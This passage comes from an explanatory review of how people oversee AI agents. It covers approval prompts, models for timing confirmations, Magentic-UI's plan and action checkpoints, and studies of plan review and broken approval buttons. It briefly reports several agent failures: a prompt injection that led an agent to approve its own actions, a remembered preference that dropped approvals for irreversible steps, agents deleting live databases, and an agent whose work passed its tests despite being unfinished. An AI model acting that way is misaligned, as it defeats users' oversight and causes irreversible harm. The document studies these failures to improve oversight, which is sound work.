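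That advice is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands. It makes sense only if reviewing a few important changes to one's own systems is very different from clicking through a test session, and the experiment didn't measure that difference. The early detection rate was only 17%, so keeping prompts few may not be enough to make a person notice a dangerous command. A reviewer probably also needs to know the system and see what the command will affect.

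Some of Anthropic's customers have drawn similar lines. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. At the health technology company Garner Health, a manager configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic chose these customer stories, so they don't show how common the practice is. But production changes and messages to other people may both be impossible to undo.

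On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on individual and team plans the following week. Current versions of Claude Code also start interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor in auto mode by default, on every plan. The exception is organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, whose sessions start in Manual mode.

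Even in auto mode, Anthropic has kept a human approval checkpoint for deleting critical folders, such as the user's home folder or the root of the file system. By default, the classifier doesn't decide on these deletions. According to Claude Code's documentation, the user gets a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the command and the agent carries on with other work. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code refuses further deletions of this kind immediately. The rule applies to only two deletion commands and can miss some forms of them, so Anthropic advises users not to rely on it in place of operating-system limits on what the agent can reach.

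## Calculating when to ask: a model of confirmation timing

Claude Code asks for approval based on the kind of action it is about to take. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) instead calculate where checks would save the user the most time over a whole task. They weigh the time each check takes against the time lost when an agent builds further steps on a mistake. In their experiment, people finished tasks 13.54% faster with checks at the calculated points than with a single check at the end.

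The formula counts only time and treats every step as repeatable. That suits a task like filling a shopping cart, but if a step is irreversible, the formula may place the check just after the harm occurs.

### What eight people did when an agent went wrong

Before writing the formula, Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use three existing agents: Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. The agents planned a trip, filled a cart with pizza ingredients, turned scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of their first task, but only the final result of the other four.

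Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was no answer either, and one participant would "rather do it myself". When the final result was wrong, they usually did four things:

- Confirm: they compared the final screen with what they had wanted.
- Diagnose: they skimmed the history, then went through it from the beginning until they found the first error.
- Correct: they told the agent how to fix that step.
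- Redo: they waited while the agent repeated that step and everything after it.

Diagnosing and redoing both take longer as more steps pile up between checks, which is why an earlier check can save time.

The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's log and its actions. In the travel task, for example, the log entry was "click July 4th" but the screenshot showed July 9th, so a user who read only the log would have missed the error.

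Some people did not follow the pattern. One who knew Overcooked well skipped part of the history, and others fixed small mistakes in the finished file themselves. Sometimes it was unclear whether there was an error, as when the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. The formula does not cover these cases because it assumes that each result is clearly right or wrong, that the user must review the steps in order, and that one error spoils everything after it.

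### The formula

Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time the user still needs to finish the task correctly is

T(i, j) = C + S × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [D(m) + K(m) + R(m) + V(m − 1)]

where the sum covers each step m from i + 1 to j.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Time to confirm the result of step j |
| S | Chance that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right, found by multiplying their success rates |
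| V(j) | Expected time from step j to the end, with later checks in the best places |
| F(m) | Chance that step m is the first to go wrong |
| D(m) | Time to diagnose the error by looking at each step from i + 1 to m |
| K(m) | Time to tell the agent how to correct step m |
| R(m) | Time for the agent to redo steps m to j |
| V(m − 1) | Expected time from the last good step to the end, with later checks in the best places |

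Each check adds C to the total, whatever the result. If everything since the last check is right, only V(j) remains. If step m went wrong, diagnosis, correction and redoing also add to the total, and the confirmed part of the task now ends at step m − 1. The redone steps can go wrong again, so they still need a check.

Zhou and colleagues leave out K when they compare schedules, because someone has to correct each error no matter when it is found. They also leave out the agent's first run through the steps, because it takes the same time wherever the checks are placed.

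Each V is the lowest T available from that point, so the calculation starts at the final check and works backwards, a method called dynamic programming. For a 16-step task, it compares only 136 pairs of i and j instead of all 32,768 possible schedules that end with a check.

### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with five steps whose success rates are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, looking at one step during diagnosis and redoing one step each take one unit of time.

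If the user has confirmed step 4, only step 5 remains. The check costs 1. There is a 0.15 chance that step 5 is wrong, in which case the user spends 1 on diagnosis and 1 on redoing and is back at step 4:

T(4, 5) = 1 + 0.15 × [1 + 1 + T(4, 5)]

This gives 1.3 / 0.85, or about 1.53.

From step 3, the user can check at step 4 or wait until step 5. Waiting has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance | Time needed after the check |
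|---|---|---|
| Steps 4 and 5 are right | 0.7225 | None |
| Step 4 is wrong | 0.15 | 1 to diagnose, 2 to redo, then the expected time from step 3 |
| Step 4 is right, step 5 is wrong | 0.1275 | 2 to diagnose, 1 to redo, then 1.53 |

Waiting takes about 2.39 units of time, including the check itself. Checking at step 4 takes 1, plus 0.85 × 1.53 for the case where the step is right and 0.15 × (1 + 1 + 2.39) for the case where it is wrong, for a total of about 2.96, so waiting is quicker.

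For the last two steps of any task, subtracting one cost from the other gives a simple condition. If step a comes before step b, with success rates pₐ and p_b, a check between them saves time only if

C < (1 − p_b) × d + [(1 − pₐ) / pₐ] × r

Here d is the time to look at one step and r is the time to redo step b. With the check, if b goes wrong, the user doesn't have to look at a again, and if a goes wrong, the agent doesn't run b on top of the mistake. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.15 + 0.18, or about 0.33, while the check takes 1 unit of time, about three times what it saves.

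### Which steps get more checks

When the same calculation continues back to the start, the quickest plan is to check after steps 2 and 5. The first check covers the two steps that fail 30% of the time, and the second covers the three more reliable steps. If the failure rate of the first two steps falls to 10%, the first check moves to after step 3.

In their account of the example, Zhou and colleagues add a check after step 3 to the original plan. The published formula scores that choice at 3.67 from step 2, which is worse than the 3.22 for waiting until step 5. Their program may therefore differ slightly from the formula and place checks somewhat more often.

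A longer simulation shows the effect of unreliable steps more clearly. Zhou and colleagues modelled a 16-step image-editing task in which the first five steps had a success rate of 0.9, the next four 0.75 and the last seven 0.95. The best schedule placed checks closest together among the four least reliable steps. In another simulation, where each confirmation took longer than the one before, the checks were further apart towards the end of the task.

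When every step had the same success rate, Zhou and colleagues' program checked after nearly every step if that rate was 0.70 or below. The number of checks fell quickly above 0.80, and at 0.99 only the check at the end remained.

That last result matters because agents now complete much longer tasks than they did when Zhou and colleagues chose their numbers. They cite success rates of 30% to 60% on whole tasks for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, and their experiment assumed that 87.5% to 93% of individual steps would succeed. For today's agents, the same formula would give fewer checks, and only one for many short tasks.

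Even with a 0.99 success rate per step, 15% of 16-step tasks contain an error (1 − 0.99¹⁶). The formula still gives a single check at the end because an occasional long redo takes less time than frequent stops, which is sensible if the agent can redo the work.

The schedule also depends on a realistic estimate of per-step accuracy. If a company uses a benchmark figure of 0.99 but its agent achieves 0.90 on the company's own work, the formula will still place a single check at the end, and 81% of 16-step tasks will contain an error by then. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating success rates from real use.

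### Testing the schedule on people

For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues recruited 48 people from a university community. Each supervised a simulated agent on three kinds of task, once with checks at the calculated points and once with a single check at the end. The simulation fixed the agent's speed and mistakes in advance, so that only the timing of the checks would differ.

| Task | Steps | Assumed success rate per step | Time to redo a step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
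|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 seconds | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 seconds | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 seconds | 15.6% |

The mistakes came from real agent runs. In the shopping task, for instance, the agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item. Participants looked through screenshots of the agent's work and marked the first wrong step, and the agent redid everything from there.

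Average completion time fell from 264.70 seconds to 228.86. Participants made more confirmations, but each took 38% less time because they only had to consider the latest steps. They also spent 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less time waiting for the agent to redo work.

The effect of intermediate checks on total time depended heavily on where the error occurred. They cut total time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they increased total time by 4.5%, because the user had already stopped to confirm several correct results.

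The 13.54% average probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. Each participant did six trials with an error and one without, and the comparison used only the six with errors. At the assumed success rates, about a third of tasks would contain no error, and in those the extra checks only add time. With today's more accurate agents, error-free tasks should be even more common.

Confirmation at the end is also a weak baseline. Zhou and colleagues chose it because most agents at the time worked that way, but the experiment can't show whether people would have done just as well with a check every four steps. A separate simulation partly addresses this by testing schedules that placed checks at random, with different average numbers of checks, and running each 5,000 times. Too few checks led to long redos, and too many wasted time on confirmations. The calculated schedule was only slightly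 quicker than the best random one, so most of the benefit seems to come from choosing roughly the right number of checks.

Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred a check at the end and two had no preference. Most disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work. But they wanted fewer checks on tasks that looked easy, and many thought shopping was trivial even though agents often failed at it. A schedule based on error rates will sometimes interrupt people when they see little reason for it.

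Participants also said that intermediate checks helped prevent harmful errors (83%). This was only their impression, since the simulated agent could do no harm.

The formula also assumes that a person who checks a wrong result always notices the error, but testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands they saw. Reviewing a finished result may be easier than judging a command. Still, a missed error would both reduce the benefit of the check and mislead the user, who would treat the faulty step as confirmed and, if the final result looked wrong, start looking for the cause in later steps.

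### When the agent cannot redo a step

Suppose step 5 in the worked example sends an email. The quickest schedule checks after steps 2 and 5. At least one of steps 3, 4 and 5 goes wrong in 35% of runs (1 − 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.85), and in those runs the user discovers the error only after the email has been sent. The formula counts this as a few units of diagnosis and redoing, even though sending a second email does not undo the first.

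A useful check has to come between steps 4 and 5. A person who looks at the result of step 4 can catch errors from steps 3 and 4, which account for 23.5 of those 35 percentage points. The other 11.5 come from errors in step 5, such as entering the wrong address. To catch those, the person must also see the proposed email and its recipient before the agent sends it. Even then, the agent could do something other than what it proposed, as it did when it selected July 9th.

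The reviewer also needs to see more than the proposed action. In the customer database, a proposed merge might show only two contact numbers, and the reviewer would need the contacts' details to see that they belong to a father and son.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some mistakes, such as permanently deleting a file, can't be measured by the time it takes to redo a step. They leave these mistakes to future work and suggest both counting money and risk as well as time, and requiring checks for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

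Including harm in the cost would solve part of the problem. Under the condition for the last two steps, a user at step 3 should check at step 4 if redoing step 5 costs more than about 4.8 units. If both steps succeed 99% of the time, the threshold rises to 98 units. A serious enough harm therefore justifies a check just before the irreversible step, even when the agent is very accurate.

However, the formula doesn't allow a check between choosing an action and carrying it out. If the agent writes the wrong address in step 5, the user can't see it until the step has run, however serious the mistake. Designers can fix this by splitting the step, so that the agent drafts the email in one step and sends it in the next. The user can then check the draft before anything irreversible happens.

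Such a check can be worthwhile even if the harm isn't enormous. Take a 16-step task with a 0.99 success rate per step, in which the last step is irreversible and any error in the chain would do harm. If a check before that step takes 30 seconds and catches half the errors, it prevents harm in about 7.5% of runs. The check saves time on average if the harm would cause more than 400 seconds of extra work, or just under seven minutes. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, that threshold rises to about 25 minutes. Restoring a production database could easily take longer.

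### Where factories put inspections

Manufacturers have long faced a similar problem in deciding where to inspect parts that pass through a series of machines. *Inspection procedures in manufacturing processes* (Genta, Galetto and Franceschini, 2020) traces the mathematical work on this problem back to 1964. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (White, 1969) describes a production line much like Zhou and colleagues' action chain. The line is an ordered series of operations, each with a known chance of causing a defect and a possible inspection afterwards.

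Factory inspection also has the same two extremes. Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues explain in *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (2018) that inspecting after every stage finds defects quickly but may cost more than it saves. If a factory inspects only finished products, a defect from the first stage may force it to repeat all the others. Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono found in *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems* (2011) that dynamic programming was the most common way to choose between these extremes, used in 29% of 62 papers.

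Many factory models include a penalty for each defect that reaches a customer, in addition to the cost of repairing defects inside the factory. Zhou and colleagues' model leaves this penalty out, but an agent designer could add a similar one for the harm from an irreversible action.

The other is the chance that an inspector makes a mistake. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, extended the backward calculation to imperfect inspections. Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, distinguished inspectors with a known, constant error rate from those whose performance varies. People who approve an agent's actions may belong in the second group, since the testers' detection rate was lower later in a session. Rezaei-Malek and colleagues found that many factory models still assume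 perfect inspection.

Engineers also have rules of thumb for deciding where to inspect. *When to Inspect!* (1996), a short note in a measurement journal, lists five from a review by Tang and Tang:

- Inspect after operations that are likely to produce defects.
- Inspect before costly operations.
- Inspect before operations where a defective item could jam the machine.
- Inspect before operations that cover up defects.
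- Inspect before assembly if rework would be costly.

None of these explicitly mentions irreversible operations, but the last two come close. In the customer database, the agent is most likely to make a mistake when it matches contacts. The merge then hides the mistake and makes it hard to repair. Three of the five rules therefore place the inspection after the agent has listed the pairs and before it merges them.

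Builders also follow the rule about concealment. Acumen's *Mandatory inspections*, a practice note for architects, describes points where construction must stop until someone has inspected or tested the work, usually because later work will hide it. An inspector who arrives after a wall is closed may have to open it again to check the pipes inside.

These rules do not always improve a production line. Peters and Williams (1984), in *Location of Quality Inspection Stations*, tested five rules of thumb and found that the performance of several was not associated with the conditions meant to justify them. Constraints on the production process also affected the results. A rule such as "inspect before costly operations" therefore needs testing against the costs of each line. The case for inspecting before an irreversible step depends less on those costs, because a later inspection cannot prevent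 the harm.

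## Approving the plan and the irreversible steps: Magentic-UI

A check just before an irreversible step can stop errors from every earlier step, but by then the agent may have spent an hour on the wrong task. In Magentic-UI, an open-source research system from Microsoft, the user therefore edits and accepts a plan before the agent starts, then approves individual actions that may be impossible to undo. In a test reported in *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), adding a simulated user raised the share of tasks solved from 30.3% to 51.9%, which gives some support to involving people in the plan. The team did not test whether people catch the agent's mistakes at the second checkpoint.

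### Agreeing on a plan

Magentic-UI is a team of agents under a lead model called the Orchestrator. A task begins like this:

1. The user types a request. If it is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question.
2. The Orchestrator writes a plan in plain English. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. For a spreadsheet of recent research papers, one agent searches the web and another writes the file.
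3. The user can rewrite, add, delete or reorder steps, or describe the changes in a message. The Orchestrator then produces a new version, and this repeats until the user presses "Accept".
4. The agents start work. If they need a new plan along the way, the user has to approve that too.

A step in the plan can cover many tool calls. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent often does more within a step than the step's description mentions. A user who accepts the step "order the pizza," for example, approves a series of clicks without seeing them.

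### Always, maybe or never irreversible

The second checkpoint covers those clicks. Developers give every type of action one of three labels in advance, and the label determines what happens when an agent proposes it:

| Developer's label | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | The action runs without approval |
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user approves or rejects it |
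| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model decides whether to ask the user |

Scrolling through a menu changes nothing, so asking for approval would only waste the user's time. The user decides on each upload because the file ends up on someone else's computer, and deleting it there may not remove every copy.

For the middle label, a model that Mozannar and colleagues call the judge receives the proposed action and the task history. It is instructed to ask the user whenever the action could affect the user's safety or security, whenever it could cause changes that are irreversible or complicated to undo, whenever it affects privacy, data integrity or the state of the system, and whenever it could affect other people. The judge should also ask if it is unsure.

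Suppose an agent ordering a pizza clicks a button marked "Continue". On the first page, this opens the delivery details, and the user can still go back. On the last page, a button with the same label charges the user's card and sends the order to the kitchen. The agent makes the same tool call both times, and the developer who labelled that call could not have known which page the agent would be on. The judge therefore has to decide from the page and the history whether the click needs approval. Under its instructions, a click that only moves the focus on a page does not need approval, but one that submits a form, sends an email or makes a purchase does.

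For an agent that works in a browser, most of the risk therefore falls under the middle label. A programmer could label the customer database's merge command "always irreversible". But if the agent merges the father and son by clicking a button on HubSpot's website, the user sees a prompt only if the judge requires one.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a stricter version that blocks forbidden actions, runs actions known to be low-risk, and sends everything else to a person. Magentic-UI's judge spares the user some of those approval requests, but it may let a final click through without approval.

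### How well a model can judge a click

Mozannar and colleagues don't report how often their judge is right. The closest evidence comes from *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), in which trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites by their consequences. Searching a site counted as safe, adding an item to a cart as low-risk, and sending an email or deleting an account as high-risk. Leading models of the time recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Training one small model on the data raised the share it recognised from 20% to 76%.

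Some of those misses would still have produced an approval prompt. Labeling a high-risk action low-risk counted as a miss, but users of the proposed system could choose to be asked about low-risk actions too. Magentic-UI's judge also has instructions to ask for approval when in doubt.

Newer models are more careful. In one set of tests in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), a user asked an agent to act on a record and wrongly said nothing depended on it. The three newest Claude and GPT models looked up the dependent records in 86–100% of runs and never carried out the request. These models were acting as the agents, not as separate judges. In another test, the smaller Qwen3.5-27B sometimes cancelled a record when another record also matched the request. In 63% of those runs, it mentioned the other match in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through.

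As with drug warnings, the share of errors stopped is the judge's detection rate multiplied by the user's. If the judge flags 60 of 100 wrong final clicks for approval and the user rejects half of those, the user stops 30. With the "always" label, the same user would see all 100 and stop 50.

A model's decision about when to ask for approval can also drift. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to delete a file from that morning without asking first. The agent saves a note that this user wants no approval requests, "even for irreversible actions". Later the user wants a failing step removed from a storage system, and removing it could loosen the system's access rules. Without the note, the agent acted unsafely in none of ten runs. With it, the agent could apply a preference from a trivial chore to a task like this one. A fixed "always" label would still trigger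 the approval prompt, regardless of the note.

### What Microsoft's tests measured

Mozannar and colleagues tested how much a person could help the agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and calculation. A language model played the user. It commented on the plan, helped when the agents asked, and answered the question itself if they gave no answer.

| Who took part (162 tasks) | Tasks solved | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
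|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | – |
| With a simulated user running on a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a simulated user who had notes on each task | 51.9% | 10% |

When the agents asked for help, they averaged 1.7 requests per task in the second row and 1.1 in the third. Those requests can't explain the whole gain, because the stronger model added 12.3 percentage points while helping in only 4.3% of tasks. The rest must have come from its comments on the plan, its own answers or chance.

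The simulated user with notes supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, and its notes often contained the solution. If all those answers were right, they would account for 18 of the 21.6 points gained. The test therefore supports involving a knowledgeable person, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from reviewing the plan.

It also has little bearing on irreversible actions, because GAIA asks for answers and has no orders to cancel or emails to regret.

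Twelve people then tried the system for an hour each, running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium tickets. Seven edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. Six thought the system didn't need to ask them before adding an item to a cart. Four wanted a third choice besides approving and rejecting an action. One noticed that the agent was not getting aquarium prices from the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The study gathered opinions and did not measure how many errors people caught.

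The last test used 24 attacks, such as fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions to steal passwords or keys. None succeeded with the normal protections on. In most cases, the agent proposed a new plan or asked permission, then waited. But the agent also worked in a sandbox, isolated from the user's private files and logins, so most attacks would have failed even if the user had clicked "approve". The test did not measure how a person would answer, or whether the system would ask about an ordinary mistake, such as sending a pizza to the wrong address.

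### When people edit the plan

A larger experiment, reported in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), did measure results with and without plan review. In it, 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action as it came up, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws.

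The share of correct results in three of the tasks shows what each kind of involvement can do:

| Task | Plan | Neither | Edit the plan | Approve each action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped the second transaction. Splitting the step in two fixed the problem, but few people did this. Once the agent was running, people who could only approve its actions could not add the missing step.

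The alarm plan was already correct, and editing made it worse. Across all six tasks, people who could edit plans slightly lowered the plans' average quality, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. Reviewers who make changes can introduce errors as well as remove them, and the formula for successive checks does not account for the errors they introduce.

In the travel task, the plan was also correct, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, an error that people couldn't catch by reviewing the plan. People who approved each action could see the choice and correct it, though more than three-quarters of their trips were still wrong. This was the only task in which approving actions significantly improved the results.

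Of the 717 attempts that used a top-rated plan, 235 still failed. In nearly all of these failures, the agent entered a wrong detail or could not produce a valid action. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Current agents would make fewer of these mistakes, but plan review cannot catch the ones that remain.

### When a plausible plan misleads

He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. Among those who could not edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the correct plans, and 87% trusted the flawed ones. The agent sometimes succeeded despite a flaw, so trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake. But the currency plan failed every time in these groups, and at least 80% of the participants had trusted it. He and colleagues think the neat numbered steps made the plans look sound.

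Making people think harder about a plan may not solve this. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing essential step. One group just clicked "Proceed". The other groups first had to identify an assumption behind the plan, consider what would happen if a key step failed, or do both.

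None of these exercises significantly reduced how often people accepted a flawed plan, compared with the plain button. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than those who imagined a failure, which Ghosh and colleagues take as a reason to prefer the first exercise. But in their adjusted analysis, people who looked for assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people who clicked "Proceed" (odds ratio 0.45). Participants also saw the finished draft along with the plan, so the experiment doesn't cleanly test approval before work begins.

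Professional developers have their own reasons to skim plans. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described shallow plan reviews, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the code later. That is reasonable for code in version control but would be a poor habit for a plan that ends in a merge or a payment.

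Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, which marks the assumptions and decisions in a plan and lets developers comment on each one. Sixteen developers planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. They did not watch the agents carry out the plans.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing and revising | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
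| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

Developers made more corrections with the better display, but took more than twice as long. They also became more willing to let the agent run alone, although they did no better on a quiz about the plan. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar result for people who reviewed an agent's finished work. A display that spelled out the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

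All 32 implementations passed the tests for the requested features, but so did the 16 that the researchers ran without any plan, so those tests can't show whether reviewing the plan helped. The tests also missed some failures. For example, one agent working from an accepted plan passed every test even though it had stopped halfway and left out the web and mobile parts.

Across both systems, agents carried out 42 of the 51 accepted requests that Felder and colleagues could trace. Most of the nine failures were missing tests or unfinished work, and a developer who had relied on the plan would not have known about them. Approval rates don't measure how faithfully agents follow plans either. This applies both to the 82% of plans that engineers approved when using a coding system called HULA and to the 39% that Claude Code users reject.

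### Whether the buttons work

Even a perfect reviewer is no use if the software doesn't carry out their decision. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* by checking what happened after someone clicked "Approve" or "Reject". They looked at three places where a decision can get lost: the model that proposes the action, the framework that runs it, and the workflow a company builds around both.

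| What they tested | Approved actions left undone | Rejected actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, 100 approvals and 100 rejections each | 7 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| CrewAI, an agent framework, after a pause | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Google's Agent Development Kit, two approvals in one reply | One of the two, in all 9 tests | – |
| Public workflows on n8n | – | 4 of 59 |

The models did well, and even some of the seven unfinished approvals were sensible. In one, a model found a price difference and asked the customer to confirm again. In another, the model cancelled one order, then asked for approval to cancel a second, even though the customer had already approved it.

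The frameworks lost approvals for more mechanical reasons. CrewAI saved the user's decision but, in workflows with parallel branches, did not reschedule the approved action after the pause. Once the researchers repaired the scheduling, all 672 approved actions ran. Google's kit carried out both approved actions when the approvals arrived separately, but only one when they arrived together, even though it received both approvals.

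A lost approval is usually safer than an ignored rejection, but it can still do harm. Google's kit lost order cancellations in these tests, so a customer could believe an order was cancelled and still have to pay for it.

The four n8n workflows made the more dangerous error of treating rejected items as approved. Three didn't check which button the person had pressed, so after a click on "Reject", one sent a reply to a customer, one published a social media post and one put a video into production. The fourth followed its path for rejected items but then recorded the item as approved.

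An approval can also stop being right if conditions change before the action runs. In tests of the Agno framework, a user approved a bank transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up some of the money, but the transfer still went ahead in all four tests with each model. In another set of tests, the user withdrew an approval while the agent was paused, and in four tests per model the old transfer ran before the framework read the new message. Where conditions can change, the software needs to check them again when the action runs.

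These results do not measure how often approval fails in practice. Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to cause trouble and repeated many of them, and CrewAI's 336 omissions came from variations on 42 tasks. The 59 n8n workflows were also selected, and even a random sample of that size would have narrowed the true failure rate only to between about 3% and 16%.

The approval must also come from a person, because an agent that can reach the approval button can bypass the checkpoint without anyone noticing. When Mozannar and colleagues turned off Magentic-UI's protections, hidden instructions on a web page led the agent to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions.

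All four faulty n8n workflows contained an approval step, so checking only that the step existed would have missed the faults. Deng and colleagues found them by running each workflow twice on the same content, once with "Approve" and once with "Reject", and looking at what each run tried to send or change.

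## Letting the agent act, then interrupting or undoing

An approval checkpoint takes time even when nothing is wrong. If a mistake is easy to fix, it may be better to let the agent work and step in when something looks odd. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports this approach with data on how people use its models, including an estimate that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. But in three well-documented incidents from 2025 and 2026, an agent deleted a company's live database, and in two of them the visible backups were lost too.

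### The case for not asking first

Testers in Anthropic's August experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so an approval prompt before every action protects less than it seems to.

A person who watches the agent work can also have better evidence than a person who only approves its proposals. In the travel task that Zhou and colleagues observed, someone asked to approve a click on July 4th would have said yes, because the date was right, but someone watching the screen could have seen the agent select the wrong date.

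Anthropic argues that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". It advises against requiring a person to approve every action, because it expects such rules to create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, so its data deserve scrutiny.

### What the usage study found

For one part of the study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Claude classified each call from its context. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Roughly 8,000 calls (0.8%) were irreversible, such as those that emailed a customer.

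Anthropic's staff could not inspect these calls by hand because of privacy rules, but they validated Claude's classifications on internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits.

The 0.8% is more doubtful, because the text of a call may not show whether anyone can undo it. Deleting a file, for example, is permanent on some systems and reversible on others. The share was far higher in the sample that Waghmare and Sufi sorted, but they counted tools rather than calls, and an agent may read a hundred files for every email it sends.

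Even a small share of irreversible calls can affect many tasks. If the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible were spread at random, 55% of 100-call chains would contain at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They probably cluster in certain jobs, such as customer service, so fewer chains would contain any, but some would contain several.

The same figure also supports asking for approval before irreversible calls. If software could identify them, a person would have to approve only one call in 125.

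The other part of the study looked at Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and start monitoring the run.

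That is plausible, but the interruption rate could rise without anyone paying more attention. Users who approve each action can object by rejecting one, while users who have turned off the prompts have to interrupt to object. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

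The agent can also stop itself, which doesn't depend on somebody watching. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. However, only 11% of Claude's stops were requests for approval or confirmation before an action, while 35% offered the user a choice of approaches. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and an agent has no reason to ask for approval if it mistakes a permanent deletion for a routine one.

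### Interrupting in time

An interruption prevents harm only if it comes before the harmful step. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. These categories don't show whether any damage had already occurred. To calculate a detection rate, Anthropic would also need to know how many errors users didn't interrupt.

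Interruption prevents harm only if a person is watching, recognises the error, and stops it in time. Suppose a person is watching when half of an agent's errors happen, recognises 60% of those, and stops half of the ones they recognise before they do harm. They would intercept 15% of the errors (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5), about the same share as the testers who approved commands one at a time.

Many users do not watch their agents closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40.2% of practitioners said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 30.8% said they reviewed changes step by step. Watching is easy when a turn is short, and Anthropic's median turn was about 45 seconds. But few people will sit through a turn at the 99.9th percentile, which grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

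An independent study suggests that most objections come after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its finished work in 45.7%. Objecting afterwards is usually soon enough for code, because the developer hasn't yet accepted the changes, but it would be too late for an email the agent had already sent.

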